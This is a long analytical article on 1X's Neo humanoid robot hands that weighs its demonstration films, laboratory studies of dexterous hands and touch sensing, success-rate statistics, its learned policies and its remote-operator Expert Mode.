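In its announcement, 1X does not identify who or what controlled Neo in any of the clips or claim that any of them were autonomous. The fullest account is Wired's report of pre-programmed and remotely steered movements. 爱范儿 relayed that report on 11 July, and 钟 did so three days later. 钟 probably took the story from 爱范儿, because both articles misspell Helix 02, a model from rival company Figure, as "Heliux 02".

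That leaves one second-hand account of Wired's reporting, which does not match the methods to particular clips or rule out that a policy controlled some of them. But the account fits 1X's earlier practice. BGR's *The 1X Neo Humanoid Robot Is Up For Order* (2025) reported that a person guided Neo remotely in most of the demonstrations in the October 2025 launch film.

The tasks offer some clues about how the hands were controlled. Sign language involves no objects, so playing back recorded movements would be enough. A recording is less likely to work for the zip, because cloth rarely hangs the same way twice, so a remote operator seems likelier. Catching a ball is hard for an operator, since a gentle toss across a table lasts about half a second and any delay between the camera, the headset and the hand uses up part of that time. Engineers could have programmed the catch and thrown the ball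 to the same place until it worked. These are guesses, which 1X could settle by stating the method under each clip.

If a person was controlling Neo as it worked the zip, the clip is stronger evidence of what the joints and motors can do than a replay would be, because the fingers made movements that were not planned in advance, against the resistance of real cloth.

Neither method needs the touch sensors, because an operator can rely on the camera picture and a plain replay takes no account of the object. Yet 1X's case for the hands depends heavily on the claim that Neo can feel an object slipping and tighten its grip. The company's best visual evidence is a set of displays of sensor data, such as pressure maps of a handshake. These show that the skin registers contact, but not that the readings changed how Neo gripped. A more useful film would show Neo lifting the same wet glass twice,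 the second time with the skin sensors switched off.

### Speed, cuts and failed attempts

1X describes the hammer and drawer shots as slow motion but gives no playback speed for the others. It also does not say how many takes each task needed, how many failed, or whether each clip is continuous.

A sped-up film can make Neo look faster than it is. If Neo takes 40 seconds to work a zip, a film at four times normal speed makes it look like 10. Viewers can check the speed of some clips by timing falling objects. A dropped ball takes 0.32 seconds to fall half a metre, or about ten frames at 30 frames a second. At double speed, it would take about five. Viewers can do a similar check with the stream of tea from the kettle.

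A cut can hide more than a change of speed can. Between shots, someone could turn a screw the right way round, straighten the cloth or put the tab between Neo's fingers, so long continuous shots are much better evidence than short ones. If Neo seated a LEGO brick correctly 80% of the time, a clip of one success would be easy to get, but it would seat ten in a row only about 11% of the time. A continuous film of ten would therefore suggest either a higher success rate or many takes.

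### What one good take is worth

Even without cuts or tricks, a successful clip proves only that the hardware can do the task at least once, with those objects and in that setting. This is still useful, because it shows that Neo's fingertips are thin enough to hold a zip tab and its fingers are strong enough to press two bricks together.

A film of a successful attempt gives very little information about how often Neo succeeds. Suppose a task works one time in five, and a crew films ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the crew gets at least one clean take 89% of the time. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

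| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a clean take in 10 attempts | Chance in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A clip therefore barely distinguishes a clumsy robot from a reliable one. Given ten attempts, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly produce a clean take, but a robot that succeeds 20% of the time still has an 89% chance of producing one. The reliable robot is only about 1.1 times as likely to do so. A single attempt that 1X announced in advance and made in front of an audience would be far more informative, because the reliable robot would be 4.5 times as likely to succeed. It would be 91 times as likely to succeed three times in a row.

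The variety of the tasks is slight evidence in 1X's favor. If Neo had a 20% success rate at each of the thirteen tasks, and the crew allowed ten attempts at each, the chance of filming at least one success at every task would be only 23%. But with twenty attempts at each, the chance rises to 86%, and another attempt at picking up a screw takes very little time. 1X also chose which tasks to publish, and had no reason to include one that never worked.

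These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. A real crew learns from its failures and may move the brick, change the lighting or adjust the program before trying again. These changes make a clean take easier to get but less representative of Neo's first attempt in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The 20% is only an example. Neo's true success rate at these tasks might be 95%, and the films would look the same. Laboratories that work on robot hands often publish their success rates, and 1X could too.

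### Near human-level, or better than human

In its announcement, 1X makes two different claims about how the hands compare with people's. It opens with "near human-level dexterity", which implies that people are still better, but later says that the hands "match or exceed human performance in fine manipulation". Both could be true if Neo were worse than people at handling things in general but at least as good with small objects. 1X does not explain the difference and reports no test against people for either claim. Dezeen repeated the stronger claim without adding a test.

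Børnich had gone further the day before the release, promising "the most advanced robotic hand in human history" on X. humanoid.guide pointed out that this claim could not be proved by a specification sheet or disproved by a competitor, and that outsiders would have to use the hand to settle it.

The claims about human performance would be easier to check, because occupational therapists already measure hand function with timed tests. In the nine-hole peg test, a person puts nine small pegs into a board and removes them, which takes most healthy adults about 20 seconds. In the box and block test, the score is the number of small wooden cubes a person can move over a partition, one at a time, in a minute. Neo could take both tests with the same equipment.

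1X could also separate the hand's performance from the policy's by having people take each test twice, once with their own hand and once by teleoperating Neo. If a person took 20 seconds directly and 60 seconds through Neo, the hand and the control link together would reach a third of human speed. The same comparison would work for zips and chargers.

The claim "match or exceed" would require Neo's average to be at least as good as people's on tests that 1X had chosen beforehand. "Near human-level" would require a stated margin, such as 80% of human speed with no more dropped objects. Either claim would also require many trials, because people rarely fail at everyday tasks. If Neo plugged in a charger twenty times out of twenty, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a hundred tries would take about 300 successes in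 a row.

### What enthusiasts and sceptics made of the films

Koetsier called the hands "a massive leap toward truly useful humanoid robots", and the range of tasks is the best reason to agree. Factories use some grippers to lift far more than 20 pounds and different ones to handle soft fruit, while Neo apparently handles both heavy and delicate objects with the same hand. According to *NEO's new humanlike hands*, a newsletter item from The Rundown Robotics, competing hands may be just as dexterous, and 1X's advantage is a hand suited to water, food and fragile things.

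The main weakness in this argument is that each clip may have had its own operator or recording. In that case the films show that the hand is versatile, but Neo would still need a policy that could switch from grapes to weights without help. Sleeper told Koetsier in an interview that Neo would ship with more hardware capability than its AI could use, and that software updates would gradually close the gap. This order of development is sensible because a company can update a policy overnight, while new fingers have to be physically fitted, but it means that buyers will pay for some abilities before Neo has them.

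The enthusiasts' other main point is the hands' speed. Koetsier described the private film Sleeper had shown him as "real-time video" of the hands moving with astounding speed. In July he noticed that many of the public clips lacked that speed, and assumed it would come later. humanoid.guide includes a 14-second clip of the fingers moving fast. Fast fingers would help in a home, both to catch a slipping glass and to finish chores sooner. Sorting 60 grapes at 10 seconds each takes ten minutes. But moving empty fingers quickly is much easier than moving them quickly around a grape, so film of fast empty fingers doesn't establish that the hands can handle objects at that speed.

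The Next Web objected that one polished clip cannot prove that Neo can repeat a task in a messy room with nobody setting it up. Its writer wanted the next demonstration to show Neo finishing an ordinary chore by itself instead of drumming its fingers. 1X released many clips rather than one, and it would have had less to prove if it had made claims only about the new hand. But it wrote that Neo can now perform "virtually any task a human can do with their hands", and The Next Web's test is a fair one for that claim about the robot.

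The best reply to Vargas's similar doubt about autonomy is that better hands are also useful to a remote operator. An owner who books Expert Mode to get the table cleared may not care who controls Neo, as long as no glasses break. But an operator costs money and sees inside the home, so this reply is more convincing for an occasional difficult job than for washing the dishes every day.

Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, dismissed most humanoid demonstrations as "polished snippets" and gave laundry as an example of the complete chores that were missing. A robot would have to empty the pockets, treat stains, sort, wash, dry and fold the clothes, and put them away. Handling a zip is a small part of that. 爱范儿 reports that early in 2026 a competitor, Figure, gave a longer demonstration in which its Figure 03 robot washed dishes in a kitchen under the control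 of Figure's own model. 爱范儿 judged that 1X still had a long way to go to match that level of autonomy.

1X does not yet promise that Neo can do all of the laundry autonomously, which Sleeper conceded in June remains difficult. humanoid.guide inferred that Neo's early value may come from many small tidying and fetching jobs. A continuous twenty-minute film of Neo clearing a living-room floor, including everything it dropped, would be better evidence of that value than another LEGO clip.

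## What laboratory experiments on robot hands have measured

A team from Illinois and California presented a hand with the same basic layout as Neo's at Robotics: Science and Systems, a conference that opened in Sydney four days after 1X released its films. *CRAFT* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a tendon-driven hand with five fingers and 15 motors in the forearm. The team 3D-printed it for under $600, with hard finger segments and soft joints that give a little on contact. They also had 20 people steer either this hand or a rival one, and published how often each hand failed.

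The competing hand was LEAP, which has three fingers and a thumb. It needs no cords because its motors sit in the finger joints. Kenneth Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University designed it so that other laboratories could build one for about $2,000. Shaw's doctoral thesis, *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands* (2026), gives separate results for LEAP.

### Strength, endurance and fragile objects

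Both teams tested strength by curling one finger and pulling on it until it slipped or moved 15 degrees. Lin and colleagues measured 15.3 newtons for CRAFT and 8.7 for LEAP, but they had replaced LEAP's motors with the ones CRAFT uses, which cost about a quarter as much. Using the same motors in both hands is a fair way to find out what the cords add, but it makes LEAP look weaker than it usually is. With its original motors, LEAP resisted 19.5 newtons in Shaw's test, more than CRAFT did.

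Shaw also lists 26.5 newtons for an adult human hand, which contradicts the thesis's claim that LEAP exceeds human grip strength. 1X's figure for Neo, up to 45 newtons, is higher than all of these, but it refers to how hard a finger pushes. Friction in the cords weakens a push and helps a finger resist a pull, so nobody can rank Neo against CRAFT until someone tests both the same way.

That friction can help a hand hold a weight. In CRAFT's endurance test, each hand held a 5-pound (2.3-kilogram) dumbbell for an hour, and CRAFT drew about half as much current as LEAP because the friction of its cords against their guides acted as a brake. 1X designed Neo's fingers to move easily when something pushes them, so they probably get less of this help and need more current to hold a heavy pan. Shaw hung 2 kilograms from one LEAP fingertip for an hour, and the motor current levelled off at less than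 half its limit. The Allegro hand, a commercial model that costs about $16,000, was too weak for the test.

In another hour-long test, CRAFT and LEAP repeatedly grasped and released a soft toy. Their average joint errors stayed below 0.01 radians, or about 1 millimetre at the tip of CRAFT's finger. But Lin and colleagues took these readings from the motors, so they would not include any error caused by a cord stretching between the motor and the fingertip. In a similar test by Shaw, the Allegro hand began to fail after 15 minutes and eventually missed one grasp in three.

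For the handling test, Lin and colleagues divided 20 students into two groups of ten, one for each robot hand. A camera tracked each student's fingers, and the robot copied their movements. Each student had two minutes to practise, then one attempt of up to 150 seconds with each of five objects.

| Object | CRAFT | LEAP | Main difficulty with LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Took more than twice as long |
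| Egg | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Slipped, or ran out of time |
| Raspberry | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Crushed it |
| Corn chip | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Crushed it |

LEAP also did worse with the fifth object, a ball, because its bulky fingers got in the way. The study supports 1X's view that fingers should yield on contact, although CRAFT does this with soft joints and Neo with easily moved motors. Careful handling can also be slow. Students took about 40 to 50 seconds to pick up one raspberry or chip, even though the researchers had already placed the arm in the best position.

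Shaw had a trained operator steer LEAP through ten tasks, also by camera. The hand picked up a toy die and a doll every time, opened a drawer 90% of the time, and succeeded 60% of the time at picking up scissors and at stacking two cups. Its average success rate was 79%, compared with 70% for the Allegro hand. Shaw then pushed on objects that the hand was holding. LEAP kept hold of a wine glass when it was pushed with 20 newtons, but a push of 4 newtons dislodged a wooden cylinder held between two fingers like a cigarette.

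### Bricks

Researchers have tested robots on all three tasks discussed earlier from 1X's films, though seldom with hands like Neo's. The most detailed recent experiment with bricks, reported in *BrickCraft* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used a two-fingered gripper. The team trained policies to press LEGO Duplo bricks into place. These bricks are twice as long, wide and high as ordinary LEGO bricks, so they are easier to line up. The team collected about 200 demonstrations for each of three kinds of step, then ran five trials on each of 16 structures.

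The robot placed the brick correctly in 207 of 240 attempts, or 86%. Two other kinds of policy, trained on the same steps, stayed below 50%. The successful policy used software that dimmed everything in the camera image except the relevant bricks, because rows of studs look much alike. When the robot failed, it had usually pressed down before the studs were aligned, bumped a neighbouring brick, or pushed so hard that a poorly supported part of the model bent.

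Robots without hands can also assemble ordinary LEGO. The machine in *Prompt-to-Product* (2025) has two factory arms, each with a tool that snaps onto a brick's studs and contains a small camera. *WorkBenchMark* (2026) sets LEGO-based building tasks at increasing levels of difficulty. A real robot, running separate programs for seeing, planning and moving, completed nine of ten tasks at each of the two easier levels and seven of ten at the next.

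1X's LEGO clip is more interesting for the hand than for the task, because Neo uses the same hand for jobs that a two-finger gripper cannot do. People can join two small parts inside one hand, holding one with some fingers and moving the other with the rest. According to *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), existing robots lack this precise coordination, and most research on many-fingered hands concerns grasps that a simple gripper could also manage.

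### Zips and bags

The experiment with hardware most like Neo's used two Sharpa hands, each with 22 degrees of freedom, as many as the fingers and palm of Neo's hand. In *TF²-Steering*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) mounted the hands on two fixed arms and collected 100 demonstrations of closing a zip. They trained six policies and gave each 20 attempts. Their own policy scored 60%, and the others scored between 4% and 56%. These scores include credit for unfinished attempts, so the robot may have closed the zip completely in a smaller share of attempts.

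When robots fail to pull a zip, it is often because they lose their grip on it. *LaST-R1* (2026) describes a gripper that slipped off a bag's zip mid-pull because friction along the zip kept changing. Neo's shear sensors are meant to detect this kind of slip.

Evidence on bags is more limited. *SimWeaver* (2026) trained a two-armed robot in simulation to put a snack into a plastic bag and lift it. The real robot succeeded in 20 of 23 attempts without any practice on real bags. But putting a snack into an open bag is much easier than opening a sealed one.

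*A gripper for flap separation and opening of sealed bags* (2026) deals with that harder problem in hospitals, where a nurse may open 100 to 240 sealed bags in a shift. The robot has to separate two thin flaps before it can pull them apart, so the researchers built a special gripper. Another company's hospital robot avoids this step by starting with flaps that are already separated. Neo's clip would be more impressive if it showed the fingers first getting hold of the film.

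### The same task with and without touch

1X argues that a hand needs to feel what it is holding. Several laboratories have tested this by running a task with touch or force sensing, then again without it.

| Task | With touch or force | Without | Attempts per version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 93% | 37% | 30 | *Dex-X* |
| Eight tasks, including inserting a plug | 89% | 70% | 160 | *RealDexUMI* |
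| Pressing Duplo bricks together | 90% | 68% | 40 | Yu and colleagues |
| Twisting a bottle cap | 67% | 51% | 20 | Chen and colleagues |
| Closing a zip | 60% | 50% | 20 | Chen and colleagues |

Touch helped in every case, but by very different amounts. In *Dex-X* (2026), the robot picked up a cube 28 times out of 30 with both vision and touch, 14 times without vision and 11 times without touch, so losing touch reduced success slightly more than losing vision. In *RealDexUMI* (2026), losing touch hurt performance most in inserting a plug and picking tea, where a camera has trouble seeing the contact. This supports 1X's case for touch in tasks like plugging in a USB-C charger.

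The brick robot, which had no touch-sensitive skin, estimated the force at its gripper from the torques in the arm's joints, much as Neo can estimate force from its motors. Without this estimate, the robot sometimes let go before it had pressed the brick all the way down. Force estimated from the joints may therefore be enough for assembling LEGO, even if Neo's skin sensors add nothing.

Touch also helps a robot keep its pressure steady. The robot in *OSMO* (2025) wiped marker off a surface with a sponge and removed 72% of it on average. Without touch it did worse, because it pressed too lightly or unevenly, or lost the sponge. Touch made the largest difference in a simulated insertion task in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose AI model, succeeded 99% of the time with touch and 31% without.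 When the part got stuck, the model tried other angles if it had touch, but kept repeating nearly the same movement if it didn't.

Cameras may be enough for simpler jobs. Using vision alone, the robot in *exUMI* (2025) succeeded more than 80% of the time at simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 40% of the time at pulling open a drawer, mostly because it pulled too hard in the wrong direction. People can also make up for missing touch. In *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand with Soft-Rigid* (2026), an operator who could only watch the hand succeeded at least 80% of the time at each of ten grasps, including picking up a dollar bill.

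*Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026) reports that a robot hand relying on touch, without cameras, failed in 73 of 100 real-world attempts to grasp objects.

Adding touch sensors can make a robot perform worse. When Chen and colleagues fed touch images into π0.5, a general policy from the company Physical Intelligence, its average score over six real tasks fell from 40% to 35%, and its zip score fell from 18% to 12%. They suspect the extra image disrupted a policy trained only on camera images. Their own policy benefited from touch because they had first trained it on large collections of touch recordings. Neo's skin will likewise be useful only to a policy trained to interpret its signals.

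The laboratory evidence supports 1X's claims about tasks such as inserting plugs, but it is weaker for 1X's zip task, where Chen and colleagues found a difference of only ten points between versions. With 20 attempts per version, that difference could easily be chance.

### How to read a success rate

A success rate sometimes counts partial successes. In *ReTouch* (2026), a robot earned half a point for lifting a bottle 15 centimetres and the other half for holding it there for three seconds. A robot that lifted every bottle and dropped it immediately would score 50% without completing the task once. Partial scores help researchers see where a policy is improving, but a user needs to know how often the robot drops the bottle.

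Robots also usually do best with objects they practised on. In Shaw's experiments, LEAP ran on a learned policy and averaged 92% over seven simple tasks in the training conditions and 82% in the test conditions. In *Coordinating Humanoid Loco-Manipulation through Action-Conditioned Latent Foresight* (2026), a humanoid robot succeeded in 86% of attempts at seven tasks under standard conditions, but only 66% when researchers arranged the objects in new ways. In the standard arrangement, its policy loaded a washing machine ten times out of ten, while the strongest competing policy succeeded only twice. The competing policy dropped the T-shirt on the way, let go before the shirt was inside the drum, or failed to open the door.

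Yu and colleagues' brick robot did about as well on new structures as on old ones, but the new structures used the same types of brick on the same kind of baseplate. A home robot faces unfamiliar cups, counters and lighting all at once.

Results also depend on whether a person or a policy is in control. As with the films, a success under teleoperation is mainly evidence about the hand, but a success rate also depends partly on the operator and the equipment. In one of Shaw's experiments, beginners used two different control systems to make a robot pass a can of crisps from one hand to the other. One beginner found the system with a virtual-reality headset so difficult to use that the robot's hands broke, and scored zero.

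### What a few trials can show

Most of these experiments give each task between 10 and 40 attempts. Such small numbers leave a lot of room for luck, which is why plugging in a charger 20 times out of 20 would still allow a failure rate of 14%. If a robot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still be reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

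(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A rough shortcut, once there are at least 20 or so attempts, is to divide three by their number.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

CRAFT broke none of its ten raspberries, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The comparison with LEAP is stronger evidence than either hand's score alone, but it is not conclusive for a single object. LEAP had all four failures in the 20 raspberry attempts, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the two hands were equally good. The egg and the chip had similar results, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the three results are not fully independent because the same ten people used LEAP for all three objects.

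The snack-packing success rate, 20 of 23 attempts, is less precise than the figure 86.96% suggests. By a standard method of calculating uncertainty, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 95%. To its credit, *SimWeaver* publishes such ranges and uses 23 consecutive attempts, which prevented the researchers from choosing the best ones afterwards.

### Why long chores are harder

A chore usually takes many steps, and small failure rates add up quickly. Suppose Neo has to put ten dishes into a dishwasher. It must grasp and place each one, which makes 20 steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a failure at one step does not affect the others, the chance that all 20 succeed is

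0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a task had 20 independent steps and Neo completed each with 95% reliability, it would finish the task without a mistake in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish in 82%. Finishing in 90% would require about 99.5% per step, and showing that a robot was that reliable would take about 600 attempts at a step without a failure.

The brick robot's average success rate of 86% per brick would likewise give it a 23% chance of placing ten in a row. Yu and colleagues also had it try to build seven complete models six times each. On average it placed more than 80% of the bricks in every model, but it usually finished longer models less often. Failures tended to come late, because a slightly loose brick made the next one harder to place. The simple calculation can therefore be too optimistic when one mistake makes the next more likely.

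This calculation can also be too pessimistic, because a robot that notices a mistake may be able to try again. If it could retry each step once, with the same 95% success rate, the chance of a step failing twice would be 0.05², or 0.25%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps would rise from 36% to 95%. The best argument for touch in a home robot may be that a hand that feels a glass slipping can correct its grip before the glass hits the floor and it is too late to retry.

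### How laboratories differ from homes

Laboratory setups make tasks easier than they would be in a home. Yu and colleagues sorted the bricks by shape and colour, put them on rails in known positions, and placed the first brick of each model by hand. In the CRAFT study, the arm was already in position, so students only had to move the fingers. To pick up a raspberry in a home, Neo would have to walk to the table, find the raspberry and reach it without knocking over other items, such as milk.

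Short experiments also miss wear. *Dexterity-BEV* (2026) reports that long, uninterrupted testing loosened the joints of robot hands and grippers, which then let objects slip slightly while folding a box and scooping popcorn. A hand that passes a test of 20 attempts may do worse after months of washing dishes. Success rates also don't measure safety, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results do not establish that the robot is safe around people.

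Neo may perform better than the robots in these experiments. Many of the teams used inexpensive hands and a few hundred demonstrations, and 1X may have better hardware and far more data. The laboratory results show how difficult the tasks are for other robots, but Neo's success rate remains unknown.

### Tests that Neo could take

Researchers have no generally accepted test of dexterity for robot hands. *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Liconti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two hands that had appeared in the same leading journal and found that their developers had only one measurement in common, the space that the fingers could reach. One earlier test covers movements within the hand but leaves out ordinary grasping, while another has 50 tasks but does not require everyone to use the same objects.

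Liconti and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, designed a test called POMDAR to fix these problems. It has 12 tasks for moving objects within the hand and six for grasping, and any laboratory can 3D-print the equipment. In several of the tasks, rails and notches prevent the arm from doing the fingers' work. The score for each task is

0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × (average human time ÷ robot time),

where correctness runs from 0 to 1. Six people provided the human times. A person who finishes in average time scores 1, and a robot could score more by being faster.

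Slowness lowers a POMDAR score only slightly. A robot that completed a task perfectly but took four times as long as a person would score 0.85, so anyone using POMDAR to check 1X's claim that Neo matches people would need to look at the times separately.

The team tried the test on the open-source ORCA hand, with one operator and 20 attempts per task. They locked some of its joints to compare versions with 5 to 16 degrees of freedom. More joints generally helped, but the gains depended on the task. Adding a third finger made grasping much better, while going from three to five without sideways finger movement made little difference. Even the full hand could not reliably rotate an object continuously in its fingers. 1X says Neo can do something close to this with a loose object, so these rotation tasks are an especially good test for it.

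Comparing Neo's hands with ORCA would require the same operator and control equipment for both. When Liconti and colleagues replaced their motion-capture gloves with an Apple headset, scores fell consistently on the two tasks they compared, because the thumb often hid the other fingers from the headset's cameras. If 1X tested Neo with its own headset and ETH Zurich tested ORCA with gloves, the difference in scores might reflect the equipment more than the hands.

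POMDAR also has no tasks with cloth, zips or plastic bags and does not test catching, all of which 1X filmed. For policies, *Evo-DexBench* (2026) proposes 30 tasks that measure how well a robot's skills carry over to new objects and related jobs. 1X has not published a score on either test. It could start with POMDAR, which the ETH team used to test four versions of ORCA in about 25 hours of robot time.

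## Who or what moves the hands: learned software and human operators

Neo's fingers can follow commands from a learned policy, a recorded script or a remote operator, and much of the software is the same in each case. 1X has described a controller for Neo's legs and body that takes directions from either a remote operator or an AI model, then calculates the forces needed to follow them without the robot falling. Because operators and models send the same kind of command, recordings of an operator at work can also be used to train the policy.

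A script is much less flexible. 1X trained one controller to copy a single recording of a person moving, which produced fluid running and pivoting. But the controller could only repeat that recording, so 1X judged it of little use for general tasks. Scripted finger movements have the same limitation.

### Redwood

Redwood is the model 1X named on its order page in October 2025. 1X's *Redwood AI* (June 2025) explains how the model controlled Neo Gamma, the prototype at the time.

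When an owner asks Neo to fetch a bottle, a language model on a remote server picks the request out of the conversation, and another program turns it into a list of numbers. Redwood uses these numbers, the camera images and a short history of Neo's joint positions and forces to produce the next movement commands. It controls the arms, hands, pelvis and legs together, so that Neo can lean towards the bottle as it reaches. Redwood generates the commands by diffusion, which starts with a random movement and refines it in steps until it suits the scene. The cycle repeats about five times a second.

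Redwood has 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for an AI model. 1X kept it small so it could run on Neo's own computer, even in a basement or garden with poor internet.

1X trained Redwood on recordings from Neo and the older, wheeled EVE, and collected some of them in its employees' homes. An operator steered the robot in some recordings, and the robot acted autonomously in others. Redwood learns movements only from the successful attempts. It also learns to estimate where Neo's hands and the relevant objects are in the camera image, and failed attempts are as useful as successful ones for that.

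Redwood already takes joint forces as an input, so it could probably use the better force readings from the new hands. But it updates only five times a second, which is too slow to save a slipping glass. The wet glass discussed earlier would slide almost 12 centimetres between updates. A faster controller in the hand would have to tighten the grip. 1X's account of Redwood does not describe such a controller or give any success rates. The closest it comes to a success rate is a continuous film of Redwood grasping unfamiliar bottles in various places.

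### The 1X World Model

On 12 January 2026, 1X introduced a different kind of policy, the 1X World Model, which plans a movement by generating a video of it. *From Video to Action* (1X, 2026) explains that 1X took this approach because models that go straight from images to movements need tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot recordings to learn tasks that people find simple. The internet holds a vast amount of video of people using their hands, and 1X argues that Neo's body is similar enough to a person's for the robot to learn from much of it.

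Imagine that the owner types "pull tissue" while Neo is standing in front of a box of tissues.

1. A server receives the prompt and one image from Neo's camera.
2. A video model generates five seconds of video, starting from that image, in which Neo's hand pulls out a tissue. This takes 11 seconds on several graphics processors.
3. An inverse dynamics model compares pairs of frames from the video and infers the movements that would take Neo from one to the other. It averages several estimates to make the motion smooth, and needs about a second.
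4. Neo carries out the movements.

The two models learned from different material.

| Model | Training material | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Video model, 14 billion parameters | Internet video, then 900 hours of first-person video of people, then 70 hours of Neo | Five seconds of video |
| Inverse dynamics model | 400 hours of robot recordings | Commands for Neo's joints |

The 400 hours include random movements, because the inverse dynamics model only has to learn how Neo's joints move its body. Almost all of the 70 hours show Neo picking things up from a table or putting them down. If Neo can iron a shirt, it must have got most of that ability from videos of people.

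The plan covers only five seconds, and 1X wrote that longer tasks would need repeated planning and a memory of earlier steps. Repeated planning could be slow. If Neo stood still for 12 seconds before each five-second movement, a minute of movement would take almost three and a half minutes.

1X had already given the same name to a 2025 model that does not move the robot. 1X used that model to predict how often other policies would succeed, and *1X World Model* presents it as a much faster substitute for trials on physical robots.

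### How often the world model worked

1X (2026) claimed in a press release that the model could "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". The company's films showed Neo operating a toilet seat, opening a sliding door and brushing someone's hair.

The technical account reports more modest results. 1X ran 30 attempts at each of eight tasks. Neo had some success at steaming a shirt, ironing a shirt, grabbing chips, opening a sliding door, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. It apparently failed every time at drawing a smiley face and pouring cereal. Thirty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, so Neo may be able to pour cereal occasionally.

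Of the six tasks with some success, only grabbing chips resembled what Neo had practised. That makes the other five more impressive, even where the success rate was low. Dish scrubbing was the hardest of them. Two versions of the model trained without first-person video of people misinterpreted the instruction and never completed the task, which supports 1X's view that human video is useful for training Neo. However, the staff who ran these comparisons knew which version they were testing.

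1X also noticed that Neo almost never succeeded when the model generated a bad video, such as one of Neo picking up the whole tissue box. 1X therefore had the model generate eight videos at once and used the best, and success at pulling a tissue rose from 30% to 45%. 1X does not say how many attempts it made. If it made 20 each way, the scores would be six and nine, and luck could easily explain the difference.

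It is also a small gain for so much extra computing. If each video had an independent 30% chance of working, and 1X could always recognise one that would work, Neo's success rate would be

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94.

Neo failed more than half the time with the best of eight videos, probably in part because the video model represents depth poorly. 1X attributes this weakness to the footage the model learned from, and says a video can look successful while the real hand stops short of the object or goes past it.

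These trials took place six months before 1X showed the new hands. Better fingers might help with the cereal box, but they would not correct a misjudged distance. On its research page, 1X calls the January model Neo's "cognitive core" and invites visitors to watch Neo "attempt the task entirely autonomously", but it gave no autonomous success rates for the new hands in its July announcement.

### Expert Mode

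Owners book Expert Mode sessions through the phone app. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that Neo probably can't handle a task lasting more than 30 seconds on its own. The operator works from 1X's headquarters in California and can see through Neo's cameras and hear through its microphones. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* identifies the operator's headset as a Quest 3, a consumer model from Meta.

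As the operator loads a dishwasher, Neo can record its camera images, the positions and forces of its joints, and the operator's commands. Each recorded moment is an example of the commands a person gave in response to particular images and joint readings. Training adjusts the policy until its commands resemble the operator's. At five examples a second, a two-minute session gives 600, though most differ very little from the one before.

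Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal watched Neo do household chores in October 2025, with a person steering it throughout. According to DroneXL (2025), Neo needed more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, two minutes to fold a sweater and five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher. It also nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher, Stern wrote (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper*, 2025).

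The operator presumably knew how to fold a sweater, so the two minutes it took must have been due to Neo's body, its older hands, the control equipment or the operator's inexperience with them, rather than a lack of training data. The test therefore supports 1X's decision to build better hands, and also shows how little Neo did alone.

Daring Fireball called the product "nothing but a scam" and did not expect 1X to reach any practical degree of autonomy. DroneXL praised 1X for admitting that it used operators while competitors released carefully edited films. "Scam" is too harsh, because 1X told buyers about the operators before they paid. In the January trials, Neo also did some short tasks without an operator. But those trials don't show that 1X can reach practical autonomy, because washing up after dinner takes much more than sometimes being able to scrub a dish.

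1X has since released the world model and new hands, but still intends to use operators. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that operators would control Neo at first because it would not be fully autonomous. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (2026) still described Neo as controlled by an operator in a headset. The best way to measure progress would be to repeat Stern's three chores with the new hands, once with an operator and once without.

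Remote work could even be the main product. Crowe, writing in The Robot Report, imagined workers controlling robots in homes, hotels and care facilities from miles away. Neo would then need good hands and a good connection, but little autonomy. The difficulty is the cost of labor, because if an operator earned $20 an hour, about 25 hours of work would use up a month's $499 subscription.

### Privacy

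An operator who uses the robot to clear a kitchen table also sees the kitchen. DroneXL reports that Børnich defended this to Stern, saying, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t make the product better."

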